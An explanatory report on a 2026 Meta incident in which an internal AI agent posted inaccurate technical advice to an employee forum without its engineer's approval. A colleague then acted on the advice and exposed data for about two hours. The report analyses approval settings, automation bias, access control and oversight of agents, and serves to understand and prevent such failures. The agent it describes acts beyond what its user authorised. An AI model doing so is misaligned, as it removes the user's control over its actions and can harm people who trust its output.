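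| An instruction was ignored or lost | The engineer or the developers had told the agent to wait | The session log, including the context at the moment of the posting call |

The explanations can be combined. An ambiguous request or a lost instruction would explain why the model called the posting tool, but not why the call went through. A complete explanation also needs a technical cause, either that the system had no confirmation step or that the step was set to let posts through without approval. A confirmation step could also have malfunctioned, but none of the accounts suggests this.

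It is hard to tell from outside Meta whether the agent had no approval step or had been set to skip it. If an engineer had chosen "don't ask again" weeks earlier, the agent would also have posted without asking, and colleagues writing up the incident might still have described the post as unapproved. Anthropic's figures show that such settings are common among users of one coding agent, but there are no equivalent figures for Meta's tool.

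The least supported explanation for the model's call is that it ignored or lost an instruction, because the reporting doesn't mention one. The request could have been ambiguous. For example, "can you look at this and figure out the answer?" doesn't clearly ask for a post or rule one out. The model could also have overstepped a clear request, as the agents did in some of the tests by Qu and colleagues. Anthropic's rules for its automated reviewer treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, and they treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an order. By that standard, a request to analyze, however the engineer phrased it, would not authorize a post.

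If Meta kept the session log, it could test whether a missing instruction led the agent to post. Wang, Alam and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, stopped each one just before the harmful step, and had the same model choose that step again five times, with the context unchanged and then with one element edited. Removing the task's request for the step or the pressure behind it at least halved the harm in 63 sessions, and repeating a rule in the user's message did so in 32. Meta could rerun the agent's decision to post in the same way, with the engineer's original words and then with "don't post anything" added. If the posts stopped, the missing instruction would be a likely cause. If they continued, better wording would not have been enough to prevent the March post.

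## Why the flawed answer was believed and acted on

Clayton told The Verge that the employee dealing with the agent was "fully aware that they were communicating with an automated bot", and cited the disclaimer in the post's footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. He seems to have meant the employee who asked the question. If so, that employee knew a machine had written the answer but probably didn't know it was wrong, since people rarely act on advice they believe to be wrong.

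### What the label told the questioner

An AI label normally goes on everything an agent posts, so readers can't use it to tell good answers from bad ones. It can only justify some general caution. Suppose an agent's technical answers are right 95% of the time and a colleague's are right 97% of the time. A reader who sees the label should then put the chance of an error at 5% instead of 3%, which is hardly enough to stop someone who was about to try the advice. How much checking an answer needs depends largely on how much damage it could do if it is wrong, and readers can't learn that from the label.

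The questioner may also have had no way to tell whether a person had reviewed the answer. The agent had posted it without the engineer's approval, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that readers of the thread could see this. Because Meta was pushing its staff to use AI, a reader might reasonably assume that a colleague had generated the answer, read it and decided it was worth sharing. The accounts also leave out whose name was on the post. If it was the engineer's, the questioner saw an apparent endorsement from a colleague along with the disclaimer. A footer stating that no human had reviewed the answer would have been a much better warning than one that only identified the author as a bot. The footer's exact wording isn't public, so it may have included such a statement.

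The reply in the thread is even harder to interpret. Clayton cited it only to show that the questioner knew about the bot, and he didn't describe its contents. It could have been a joke about getting help from a machine or a skeptical follow-up question. A skeptical question would mean the questioner had at least started to check the advice.

### Why an agent's advice can be fluent and unsafe

Developers train language models partly to give answers that people or automated tests rate highly. As a result, the models' answers are usually clear and confident, even when the models lack a crucial fact. People who don't know enough to answer well often hesitate or become vague, and their colleagues learn to notice this, but a model's text gives fewer such signs.

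The risk is greater for a company's internal systems, because little public text describes them. An agent has to rely on the internal documents and code it can read, which may be out of date. Amazon had a similar case in the same month. According to Amazon, one of several outages on its retail site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki". None of the reports on the Meta incident describes what its agent had read. But if Meta's systems were still as thinly documented as Gergely Orosz found them in 2022, the agent may have had little information to work from.

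Many developers have had similar experiences. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers, 75.9% reported receiving confident answers that were out of date, and 70.7% reported receiving code that was syntactically correct but logically wrong.

Advice can also solve the reader's problem and still be unsafe. In a hypothetical case, a program fails because it can't read a table, and an agent suggests giving a group of employees permission to read it. The person who asked makes the change and the program runs, so the answer seems right. But if the group has 5,000 members, all of them can now read the table. The wording of the advice wouldn't reveal this danger, which comes entirely from the size of the group. The Verge describes the Meta agent's advice only as inaccurate, so it may have been nothing like this example.

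### What an experienced colleague might have known

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, argued in the Guardian that an agent lacks an experienced engineer's tacit knowledge of what breaks and who is affected. People gain this knowledge from experience and mostly never write it down. In the hypothetical case above, a long-serving colleague might have known that the group was enormous, perhaps because somebody had made the same mistake two years earlier. An agent could find that out only if someone had recorded it where the agent could read it, or if the agent looked up the group's membership.

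According to The Verge, Meta responded that the agent did nothing beyond posting inaccurate technical advice, which a human could also have done. That is true, but O'Reilly's argument implies that an agent is more likely than a human to make such a mistake. The Verge replied that a person might have tested the answer and weighed it more carefully before posting it, which is plausible but not established. Settling the question would require a count of how often agents and employees give harmful advice on Meta's forums, and no such count is public.

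Another reason to expect a difference, which neither Meta nor The Verge mentions, is that people choose whether to answer a technical question on a forum. Most employees who see one don't reply, often because they don't know the answer, so those who do reply tend to know something about the subject. An agent will answer almost anything its user gives it. The engineer in the March incident may not have known the answer, since they asked an agent to analyze the question. Without the agent, they might have posted nothing, and the questioner would have kept waiting for someone who knew the system.

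O'Reilly's argument is strongest as a comparison between the agent and the specialist the questioner was presumably hoping to hear from. A recent hire or an engineer from another team would lack much of the same tacit knowledge and might still reply. An agent can also read far more code before answering than most colleagues would.

### How often people follow a wrong answer from an AI

Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, told ITPro that the agent could do this damage without special access rights, as long as a person believed what it wrote. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough, and recent experiments with chatbots suggest that this tendency is strong.

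In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments, with 1,372 participants in total, using puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot next to each puzzle. The researchers had secretly set it to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

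The first experiment tested 359 people in a university laboratory. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8% of the time. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the machine's answer as their own without evaluating it.

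Some of the 79.8% would have been wrong anyway, because the chatbot made the same errors people tend to make unaided. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a fairer measure of the harm, but it understates the effect of consulting the chatbot because it includes puzzles that people answered without opening it.

In one of the other two experiments, a 30-second limit made little difference to how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers (72.3%, against 74.6% without a limit). But people who rejected its answer were more likely to give a wrong one of their own when rushed. Money and feedback, tested in the other experiment, had a larger effect. When participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right, they rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but still accepted more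 than half.

These experiments are relevant to Clayton's statement because the participants knew they were consulting an AI, and most of them followed its wrong answers anyway. But the participants were not engineers solving problems in their own field, the stakes were tiny, and anyone could check an answer with a little arithmetic. An engineer who can change access to sensitive data has far more reason to be careful. On the other hand, the person who asked the question at Meta did so because they were stuck, and was probably less likely to spot the error than someone solving a short puzzle. Engineers also rarely find out immediately whether a change was safe, and in the Meta incident that feedback came too late to prevent the exposure.

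Being stuck may make people more receptive to AI advice. According to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who receive such advice are less willing to admit they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are rewarded for accuracy. An engineer who would otherwise have decided that they didn't understand a system well enough to change it may no longer think so after seeing an answer.

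The experiment closest to engineering work is the Anthropic test described in the previous section, in which 13.6% of paid testers rejected a plainly dangerous command. But those testers were deciding whether to approve an agent's actions in an assigned exercise, and they had less at stake than an employee working on a live system.

### Whether labels and warnings help

Clayton's evidence of a label would matter more if labels made people noticeably more careful. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI model wrote all the messages, but some participants saw a label saying the author was an expert AI model, others saw one saying it was a human policy expert, and the rest saw no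 label.

The messages raised support for the policies by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their views shifted about as much as those of participants who saw no label. Any effect of the label was probably small (the difference was 0.11 points, 95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also did not significantly change how accurate people judged the message to be.

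This supports the idea that people can be just as convinced by something when they know a machine wrote it. But these were policy arguments, and the researchers had corrected the factual errors in them. Agreeing with an argument in a survey also commits the reader to much less than changing a live system on an AI's advice. The participants read about an "expert AI model", which may have sounded more reassuring than whatever Meta's footer contained.

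Other studies differ on how labeling text as AI-written affects readers. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes one in which people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. In another, people who learned that an AI had written some advice rated its source as less competent but were just as willing to use the advice. The second result seems closest to Meta's account, in which an employee knew the answer came from a bot and acted on it anyway.

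A warning that asks the reader to do something may work better than a bare label. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 online workers answer difficult questions alone and then again after seeing a chatbot's advice, which was right or wrong at random. One group's advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On logic questions from a law-school admission test, when the chatbot disagreed and was wrong, people who saw the reminder kept their own answer 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those who didn't. They were no less willing to accept good advice. When people estimated the number of beans in a jar from photographs, the reminder brought no clear overall improvement.

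Even where the reminder helped, people abandoned their own answer for a wrong one 44% of the time. Bo and colleagues also caution that the effect may fade, because people learn to ignore a warning that appears on everything. Their participants saw the reminder at most four times, whereas a Meta engineer in March 2026 may have seen AI disclaimers every day.

The design also differs from the Meta incident in that participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the chatbot's. Bo and colleagues note that this alone tends to make people more careful. The questioner at Meta may not have had a theory before the agent replied.

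### How developers check AI output

Software developers work with AI tools every day and know that they make mistakes, and many say they distrust them. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* summarizes the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Of nearly 50,000 respondents, 84% used or planned to use AI tools, but 46% did not trust their accuracy and 3% trusted it highly. The share who didn't trust it had been 31% a year earlier, according to ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*.

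In the same survey, 75.3% of developers said they would turn to a co-worker when they didn't trust an AI's answer. The questioner had in effect already done this by posting on a forum where colleagues answer questions, but an agent replied there anyway. People who go to a forum for a human opinion lose that safeguard if another employee's agent answers first.

Developers can distrust AI in general and still not check each answer. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, only 25.0% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such bugs (a correlation of −0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1). These findings are based on 116 people's descriptions of their own habits. They also concern code, which developers can usually test before it does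 any harm, whereas advice about settings on a live system may be impossible to test first.

Some research suggests that developers do check AI advice. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors* (2026) concludes that software engineers often go to a language model first but still verify its output and use their own judgment. Waters (2026), in *Stack Overflow Survey*, similarly describes "trust but verify" as developers' default, although he notes that Stack Overflow recruited respondents mainly through its own channels. Laboratory studies may also make developers look more careless than they are. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants judged code they didn't own and faced no consequences for accepting bad advice, and the paper acknowledges that developers may check more carefully when a real project is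 at risk.

Developers probably check more than the participants in the puzzle experiments did, but selectively. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) reviews earlier work on when people check. In one study, 22 professional analysts verified AI-generated data analyses. They first looked at what the tool had done, and only asked whether the result made sense after something looked wrong. In other experiments, people relied more on an AI when its output took more effort to check. The questioner may have had an answer that looked fine and no easy way to test it.

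### Which checks could have prevented the exposure

Clayton told The Verge that the exposure would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had "known better, or did other checks". The "known better" part is close to circular, because an engineer who knew enough to see the mistake might not have needed to ask on the forum.

The second half is more useful, but Clayton didn't name any checks. The table lists checks an engineer in this position could plausibly have made. The costs are rough estimates for a large company, not figures from the reporting.

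| Check | Likely cost | What it might have caught |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the engineer who ran the agent | One message, then minutes or hours of waiting | That nobody had reviewed the answer |
| Ask the team that owns the system | Hours, perhaps a day | The error itself |
| Read the relevant code or documentation | Minutes to hours | An error that contradicts what is written there |
| Ask a second AI model | Seconds | Careless slips, but perhaps not a gap in knowledge of Meta's systems |
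| Try the change on a test system | Minutes if one exists | Advice that doesn't work, but perhaps not its effect on access |
| Look at who has access after the change | Minutes | The exposure, once it had begun |

Messaging the engineer was probably the easiest check with a good chance of working. The engineer had not approved the post and would presumably have said so. But the questioner would have done this only if they suspected that nobody had read the answer, and a label showing that an AI wrote it doesn't necessarily raise that suspicion.

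Asking the team that owned the system was the most reliable check, because that team was the most likely to have the tacit knowledge O'Reilly describes. But it was slow, and if the questioner was waiting for one of those specialists to reply in the thread, asking them amounted to ignoring the agent's answer. A test system is a good way to find out whether advice works, but the hypothetical change to the table's reader list would have passed such a test. The test might have used dummy data and a handful of accounts, so nobody would have noticed that the change would let thousands of people read the real table. Checking the access list after the change could have shortened the exposure from almost two hours to a few minutes, though it would not have prevented it.

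Several of these checks might well have caught the error, so Clayton's claim is probably true. It is much weaker as an account of how to prevent the next incident, because someone would have to make the same checks on every answer. Suppose an agent's advice is safe 99 times in 100 and a proper check takes half an hour. Catching one unsafe answer then takes 50 hours of work. A company might gladly spend that time to avoid a serious data exposure. But an individual engineer would have to stop work a hundred times and would find nothing wrong on 99 of them, and in March 2026 Meta's engineers were also under pressure to use more AI. If the agent improves until it is safe 999 times in 1,000, catching each unsafe answer takes 500 hours, so engineers have less reason to keep checking as the agent becomes more reliable.

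Even diligent engineers would miss some wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with money at stake and immediate feedback still accepted 57.7% of the wrong answers. Suppose engineers at a large company do far better and stop nine unsafe answers in ten. If they receive 100 unsafe answers a year, they will still act on ten. That may be tolerable when a mistake breaks one person's program, but not when it can give unauthorized people access to sensitive user data. A company whose only safeguard against such exposure is its employees' judgment should expect it to happen occasionally.

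Amazon accepts this point in its account of its own outage. It describes the outage as a user error but adds that its systems had allowed the error to have "broader impact than it should have". In both cases, an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool and the damage spread. Clayton, in a statement to The Verge, attributes the failure to the engineer and doesn't mention the systems that let one action have such wide effects. Landymore reads the statement as shifting the blame to human error.

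Amazon's response is less clear. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites internal documents obtained by CNBC in which Dave Treadwell, the executive who runs the retail site's infrastructure, promised "controlled friction" for changes to its most critical parts. Treadwell also wrote that the company had not yet fully established safeguards for using generative AI. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools, and says only that it fixed the issue and updated its internal guidance.

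Amazon had gone further after an earlier outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* repeats a Financial Times report that in two AWS outages involving AI tools, engineers had not needed a second person's approval before finalizing changes. Amazon's statement, quoted in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* (2026), lists "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to the live systems that customers use) among the safeguards it added. A rule like this doesn't depend on the engineer feeling suspicious, because the second person has to look every time. The review can become a formality, as repetitive approval prompts do, but it still brings in someone who wasn't stuck on the problem or hoping for an answer.

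In the same statement, Amazon pointed out that people can misconfigure access controls with any developer tool, "AI-powered or not". Meta made much the same argument when it said that a human could have given the same advice. Both companies are right, but their point weakens the case for relying on individual checks. Colleagues have always been able to post bad advice, so Meta needed a safeguard against an engineer following it long before anyone connected an agent to the forum.

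### The case for holding the questioner responsible

There is still a serious argument that the questioner was at fault. Engineers have always copied commands from websites and taken tips from colleagues, and the usual professional rule is that whoever runs a command is responsible for what it does, because the author of the advice, human or machine, can't see exactly where the reader will apply it. The questioner was probably the only person who had the answer, knew what they were about to change and could still decide not to do it. Anyone with permission to make changes that affect sensitive data also has a duty to find out what a change will do, and the questioner should have taken more care than usual because no named specialist had vouched for the answer.

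In *Cognitive Surrender* (2026), software engineer Addy Osmani distinguishes between delegating work to an AI while "still owning the answer" and feeling that there is nothing left to check. He thinks most engineers go from the first to the second without noticing, but he clearly regards owning the answer as the standard they should keep to.

The experiments also give this argument some support. Shaw and Nave more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers by offering them small rewards and telling them how they had done, so professional accountability might have a larger effect. If a company tells its staff that any damage is the system's fault, some of them will probably check its answers less.

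However, the same rule applies to the engineer who ran the agent, since whoever starts a program is responsible for what it does. Clayton doesn't mention this responsibility in the statement. The questioner, unlike the engineer, had not chosen to use an AI tool and may have wanted to hear from a person.

The questioner can be at fault even if Meta's safeguards were inadequate, just as a driver who runs a red light is at fault even at a badly designed junction that the city should fix. How much blame the questioner deserves depends on the text of the advice, which Meta has not released. If the agent recommended opening a sensitive system to every engineer in the company, a competent reader should have stopped. If it recommended a change that looked routine, and only the team that ran the system could see how it affected access, most careful engineers would probably have made the same mistake.

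## How one employee's action exposed data for two hours

Meta has not published the technical change that exposed the data. The Verge reports that the agent did nothing beyond posting its advice, so the exposure began with an employee's action on Meta's systems. The employee may have changed a group or a permission, run a command that switched off a check, or copied data to a place where many employees can read it. Meta's systems presumably accepted the action as legitimate, since none of the accounts mentions anyone bypassing a control.

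### How one change can open many datasets

This is a general explanation of access control at large companies, and it may not match what happened at Meta.

Large companies mostly give access to groups, because nobody could keep thousands of lists of individual names up to date. When one group contains another, everyone in the inner group gets all of the outer group's permissions, including those granted years earlier by someone who had a much smaller group in mind.

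Datasets also usually inherit permissions from the folder that contains them, unless someone sets different ones. Giving more people access to a folder therefore gives them access to everything that inherits its permissions, including whatever colleagues add later. Moving data to a folder that more people can read can have the same result, even if nobody changes any permissions.

If the company controls access table by table, an engineer who needs only the error codes in a shared table can also read the email addresses in the next column.

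Programs often run under service accounts, which are identities for software. A dashboard that runs under a service account may show its viewers anything that account can read. Giving the account more access can then expose more data to everyone who can open the dashboard, even though the list of people allowed to read the underlying table hasn't changed.

In a hypothetical example, the 25 members of a group called "report-readers" can read a folder of six datasets. Two years ago, another team also gave the group access to two datasets of users' support messages. An engineer outside the group runs a program that fails because the engineer's account can't read one of the six datasets. Someone suggests adding "all-engineers", a group of 4,000 people that includes the 25, to "report-readers". The engineer makes this one change, and the program works.

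| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People with access | 25 | 4,000 |
| Datasets they can read | 8 | 8 |
| Combinations of person and dataset | 200 | 32,000 |

The engineer needed one new combination but created 31,800. Of these, 7,950 involved the support messages, which the engineer may not have known the group could read.

A group of 4,000 would not be unusually large at Meta. The company manages data access for tens of thousands of engineers, according to PPC Land's report on a presentation by two Meta engineers in August 2025. The accompanying engineering post (Meta, 2025) describes a similar structure in the company's data warehouse, a central store for analytics and AI. Tables sit at the bottom of a hierarchy, below the on-call engineers who manage them, their teams and the larger organizations. Access depends on roles that follow this hierarchy.

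People made this kind of mistake long before AI agents advised them. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* cites anecdotal evidence that administrators often grant too much access when they fix access-denied errors. Users probably don't notice the extra access, so they don't complain as they would about a file they can't open. Such a fix "may only get noticed after the security vulnerability gets exploited", according to *Multiview*, which presents a tool for avoiding these errors.

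### What the usual safeguards would have had to catch

Many companies require a second person to approve sensitive changes. In the hypothetical example, the reviewer would see one added line containing two familiar group names. To spot the danger, the reviewer would have to look up how many people one group contained and what the other could read. The team that owned the support messages would probably object immediately, but it might never see the request, because the engineer was changing a group and not the team's datasets.

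A staged rollout applies a change to a small share of machines or users first and stops if something goes wrong. It works well for changes that cause errors, but excess access doesn't cause errors and may even reduce them because the system refuses fewer requests. Staging by user could still limit the damage. A first stage of 1% would have opened the data to 40 engineers instead of 4,000, but the rollout would have continued unless someone was monitoring who could read the data.

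Automatic policy checks are better suited to this problem. Software works out the full effect of a change before it goes live and blocks any change that breaks a rule, such as "no group of more than 500 people may read users' messages". Multiview does something similar for administrators. It generates several ways to fix a refused request, keeps added permissions to a minimum, and reports how each fix would affect access across the system. But a rule about users' messages works only if someone has labeled the data correctly. If nobody had marked the support datasets as user data, the check would have allowed the change.

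Alerts can shorten an exposure but don't prevent it. Das, Bhagwan and Naldurg built Baaz, a Microsoft Research system that monitors permission changes on file servers, wikis and databases and warns administrators about likely errors. It looks for small inconsistencies in people's permissions, so it might miss a change that gives 4,000 people identical new access. A company would also want an alert for any sudden jump in the number of people with access.

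No published account indicates which of these safeguards, if any, covered the systems in the March incident. If Meta had all four, the first three failed to stop the change or didn't apply to it. An alert may have worked, since something led Meta to end the access after almost two hours.

### The "additional issues"

Meta's incident report mentioned other problems besides the agent's advice and the employee's decision to follow it. Engadget describes them as "unspecified additional issues that led to the breach".

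If these issues were necessary for the exposure, the same advice would not have exposed the data on a system without them. Blaming only the agent or only the employee would then leave out part of the cause and lead to incomplete repairs. Even if Meta stopped agents from posting on the forum, another mistaken change from any source could still expose the same data.

Clayton's claim that better checks by the engineer would have prevented the incident can also be true. But it doesn't show that the engineer's decision was the main cause, because removing any one of an accident's necessary conditions prevents it.

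Engadget's wording places the "additional issues" among the causes of the exposure, and no other account contradicts it. However, the phrase is Engadget's paraphrase of a report that only a few outsiders have seen, and incident reviews often list problems that made matters worse without causing them. The issues might instead have lengthened the exposure, for example by delaying the repair.

### Meta's design for agents and warehouse data

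Seven months before the incident, Meta had described a way for AI agents to manage access to its data warehouse. One agent helps the person who wants data by suggesting less sensitive tables, allowing limited exploration, or writing a request for permission. Another handles requests for the data's owner, following the owner's written procedures, and can configure access rules for the team. At the time, people still oversaw the requests and negotiations, though Meta expected the agents to become more autonomous.

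The post explains one use in detail, a "partial data preview" that lets an employee look at a small amount of restricted data. It combines four controls:

- **Context:** the system looks at the employee's recent work, such as tasks, posts and incident reports, to judge why they want the data. Someone woken at midnight to repair a pipeline probably needs data related to that repair.
- **Query-level control:** it examines the form of the query, for example whether it asks for a total or a random sample.
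- **A data-access budget:** each employee gets a daily allowance based on how much data they usually access.
- **Rule-based risk checks:** fixed rules limit what the agents can decide, in case an attacker manipulates an agent or it malfunctions.

Meta also stores the decisions and logs, lets data owners review them, and tests the system every day against real past requests.

The reporting doesn't connect these controls to the systems exposed in March, which may not have been part of the warehouse. If the controls did apply, the budget could have limited how much each unauthorized employee could read. The rule-based checks would have been less relevant, because they apply to an agent's decision about access, whereas the March agent posted advice on a forum and a person carried it out.

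Meta (2026) describes a broader approach in a post of 29 June on running agents safely across its infrastructure. Permissions depend on who is acting, what they are doing and what they are acting on. An agent might be allowed to do anything to a test database but not to modify a live one that contains security controls. Every agent gets its own credentials, and its requests also identify the person it is working for, so investigators can tell the agent's actions from the person's in the logs.

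These restrictions would not have stopped the employee in March from following the agent's advice, because the system would have identified the employee making the change as human. The post describes a similar weakness, in which another system acting on an agent's behalf can "launder" the agent's identity, so the restrictions on agents no longer apply.

Meta says it wants its infrastructure to be safe by default for people as well as agents. At a conference earlier that month, it presented a tool called AccessMate, which *Meta's AI & Data 2026 (2026)* describes as using "zero-standing-permissions". This generally means that people have no permanent access and get it only when they need it. A mistaken change to a group would then expose less data, unless the group qualified for access automatically. Neither the post nor the conference program mentions the March incident, so they are weak evidence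 that Meta made these changes because of it.

### Two outside diagnoses

VentureBeat argues that the failure came after authentication, the step that confirms who is using a system, and that nothing then checked whether the agent's actions matched what its operator wanted. It compares this to a "confused deputy", a trusted program that someone tricks into misusing its authority.

This is a reasonable description of the forum post, if the engineer had not wanted one, but a poor description of the exposure, because the agent didn't open the data. VentureBeat lists four gaps in companies' defenses, three of which have no visible connection to the case: missing inventories of agents, credentials that never expire, and agents that delegate to one another without verification. The reports don't suggest that Meta had lost track of the tool or that its credentials were old, and they mention only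 one agent.

Meta needed a check on the effects of the employee's action. This is also a problem of access management, but it concerns the employee's permissions rather than the agent's. A check on intent, which was also missing, might not have flagged the action, because the employee who acted on the advice presumably meant to solve a technical problem and did what they intended.

The employee arguably fits the role of confused deputy better than the agent does, since the employee had the authority and used it on the suggestion of a program that may have had none. The fit is imperfect because nobody was trying to trick the employee. Kairinos described this part of the incident more accurately when he told ITPro that the agent needed only a person's trust to cause the breach. He called this a "fundamentally different threat model" from the one most organizations plan for.

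Tarek Nseir, another outside commentator, compared the agent to an intern given access to critical data. The comparison works as an argument for least privilege, but it assumes the agent could read the data. The accounts describe employees gaining access but don't indicate whether the agent ever had it. An intern who posts bad advice on a forum would be a closer comparison. That intern could cause an exposure without access to anything sensitive, so the company's protection depends on what happens when a more senior colleague follows the advice.

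Gidi Cohen, who runs the security firm Bonfy.AI, also uses the intern comparison. In *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026), he says companies should treat agents like "very fast, very forgetful junior interns". He blames Meta for giving agents too much freedom with sensitive data, which has the same weakness as Nseir's version. But he also describes how the agent's reasonable-looking plan led to the exposure, and says neither the engineer nor the agent had a lasting idea of who should see the data. That is plausible, although he gives no evidence from inside Meta. His remedies include limiting the data an agent can use and inspecting its output before it reaches internal sites. An inspection for sensitive data would have passed a post containing only bad instructions. Cohen's company also sells such a product, so he has an interest in the diagnosis.

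### Finding and ending an exposure

The two hours cover the time taken to notice that people could see too much, work out which change caused it, reverse that change, and confirm that the data was closed again. The reporting gives only the total, so the length of each stage is unknown. If noticing took most of the time, Meta needed better alerts, whereas a slow repair would suggest that changes were hard to trace or undo.

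Reversing a change doesn't always end the exposure. In the hypothetical example, removing "all-engineers" from the group would restrict access to the eight original datasets again, but it would not remove copies that a scheduled program had made in the meantime or results that someone had already downloaded. Meta runs many such programs. According to the Meta conference program, the company runs millions of jobs a day on Spark, a system for processing large datasets, or about 83,000 every two hours for each million. Very few of them would have had any reason to read the data exposed in March, but with so many running, an investigation has to look at software as well as people.

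According to the same program, an AI agent investigates about 1,500 incidents a day at Meta, or roughly 125 in two hours. Most are presumably far less serious than the March exposure, but staff have to recognize a data exposure among many other problems. It may look less urgent than an outage because everything appears to work.

By those standards two hours is fairly quick, though for thousands of employees it is ample time to open a file.

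Access logs are the main evidence of what people did during the two hours. A good log records which account read which data and when. If it covers every read and shows none by anyone outside the authorized group, investigators can be fairly confident that the data stayed private. A log is not enough to establish this if it records only changes to data, or if one service account reads on behalf of many people. Logs also don't show what someone did after reading the data, such as photographing the screen or telling a colleague.

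Misuse is harder to establish than access because it depends on purpose. An engineer running an ordinary search during the exposure might unknowingly get results from a newly opened table, and the log of that unauthorized access could look almost identical to one left by someone deliberately seeking private information. To distinguish them, investigators would have to compare the access with the person's work, much as the warehouse design does, or ask the person.

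Meta has staff and software for this work. In *Autonomous Policy Validation*, a conference talk on 24 March, Huang (2026) described AI agents that Meta had built to analyze logs and other evidence for violations of its user data access policy. The talk's summary doesn't mention the incident, which happened about two weeks earlier.

The unnamed source in Engadget's summary reported no evidence of misuse. This is reassuring only to the extent that the logs were complete and someone had finished reviewing them. Meta has not released the number of unauthorized reads or described what it checked.

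### The June 2026 exposure

Three months later, Meta had another internal data exposure, apparently not involving an AI agent. Its Model Capability Initiative recorded US employees' keystrokes, mouse movements and screen content to train AI models to use computers. On 22 June, an internal notice warned that "employee data across 45,000 hive tables" (Hive is a data storage and query system) was open to anyone at the company, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. The data included private conversations and performance information. Paul and Singh of Reuters quote an employee who had used a work computer to view personal tax and medical records and believed that thousands of others had too.

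The immediate cause was a mistake in access control. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote to staff that "we had misconfigured ACLs" (access control lists) and that the company had to "track down every data access and understand it". WIRED reported at the time that it wasn't clear whether AI had played any role. According to The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, Bosworth later said in an interview that a researcher working with the data had put it in the wrong place, and that Meta didn't suspect foul play. The two explanations are compatible. If the researcher saved a processed copy in a location with looser permissions, anyone who could read that location could read the copy.

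Meta's first fix did not end the exposure. Outlook Business reports that Meta discovered the problem on Thursday 18 June and that engineers deployed a fix within four hours, but on the following Monday an engineer warned that the data was still open. Engineers would probably have discovered this if they had tried to open the data from an ordinary employee's account after the first fix. None of these reports establishes how long the data had been open before 18 June.

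Bosworth had earlier assured employees that the program was "tightly controlled" and had the same access controls as other sensitive datasets, according to internal posts that WIRED saw. He later acknowledged that it had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. That gap is a good reason not to assume that the controls described in Meta's engineering posts were working on any particular system in March.

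Meta rated the June exposure SEV2, one level below the March incident, on a scale where zero is the most severe, according to *Tom's Hardware's Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes*, which cites Business Insider. The rating was lower even though the June data was open to the whole company and for much longer. This may have been because the data came from employees, whereas the March exposure included user data. Meta paused the program on 22 June while it investigated. The program was still suspended two months later, according to *Business Standard's Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired (2026)*, and Meta said that participation would be optional if it returned.

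If Bosworth's account is right, a person with legitimate access can cause this kind of exposure without an AI agent, by putting data in the wrong place. A single case can't show whether agents make such exposures more common, but they might if they give wrong answers to people who would otherwise have waited for a specialist. Restricting agents would reduce that risk but would not have prevented the researcher's mistake. An automatic check on who can read sensitive data, including copies of it, could catch both kinds of error.

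## What Meta said about the incident and what it did not say

Meta commented to at least three outlets in the three days after the story broke:

- On 18 March 2026 a spokesperson confirmed the incident to The Information and added that "no user data was mishandled".
- By 19 March Tracy Clayton had repeated that assurance to The Verge. He also said that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", that the employee dealing with it knew it was a bot, and that better checks by the engineer who followed the advice would have prevented the incident.
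- On 20 March the Guardian carried the same assurance about user data. Meta also told the newspaper that a human could have given wrong advice too, and that the internal alert showed how seriously it takes data protection.

Clayton's statement is the most detailed of the three. As quoted by The Verge, it doesn't mention any change to the agent, the forum or the permissions that let one employee's action expose the data, or promise a published account. ITPro reports that the incident prompted a security review, but Meta normally keeps such reviews internal.

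### "No user data was mishandled"

"Mishandled" has no fixed technical meaning, and the sentence does not specify who might have done the mishandling, so Meta could have meant at least four things.

| Possible meaning | Compatible with the exposure? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
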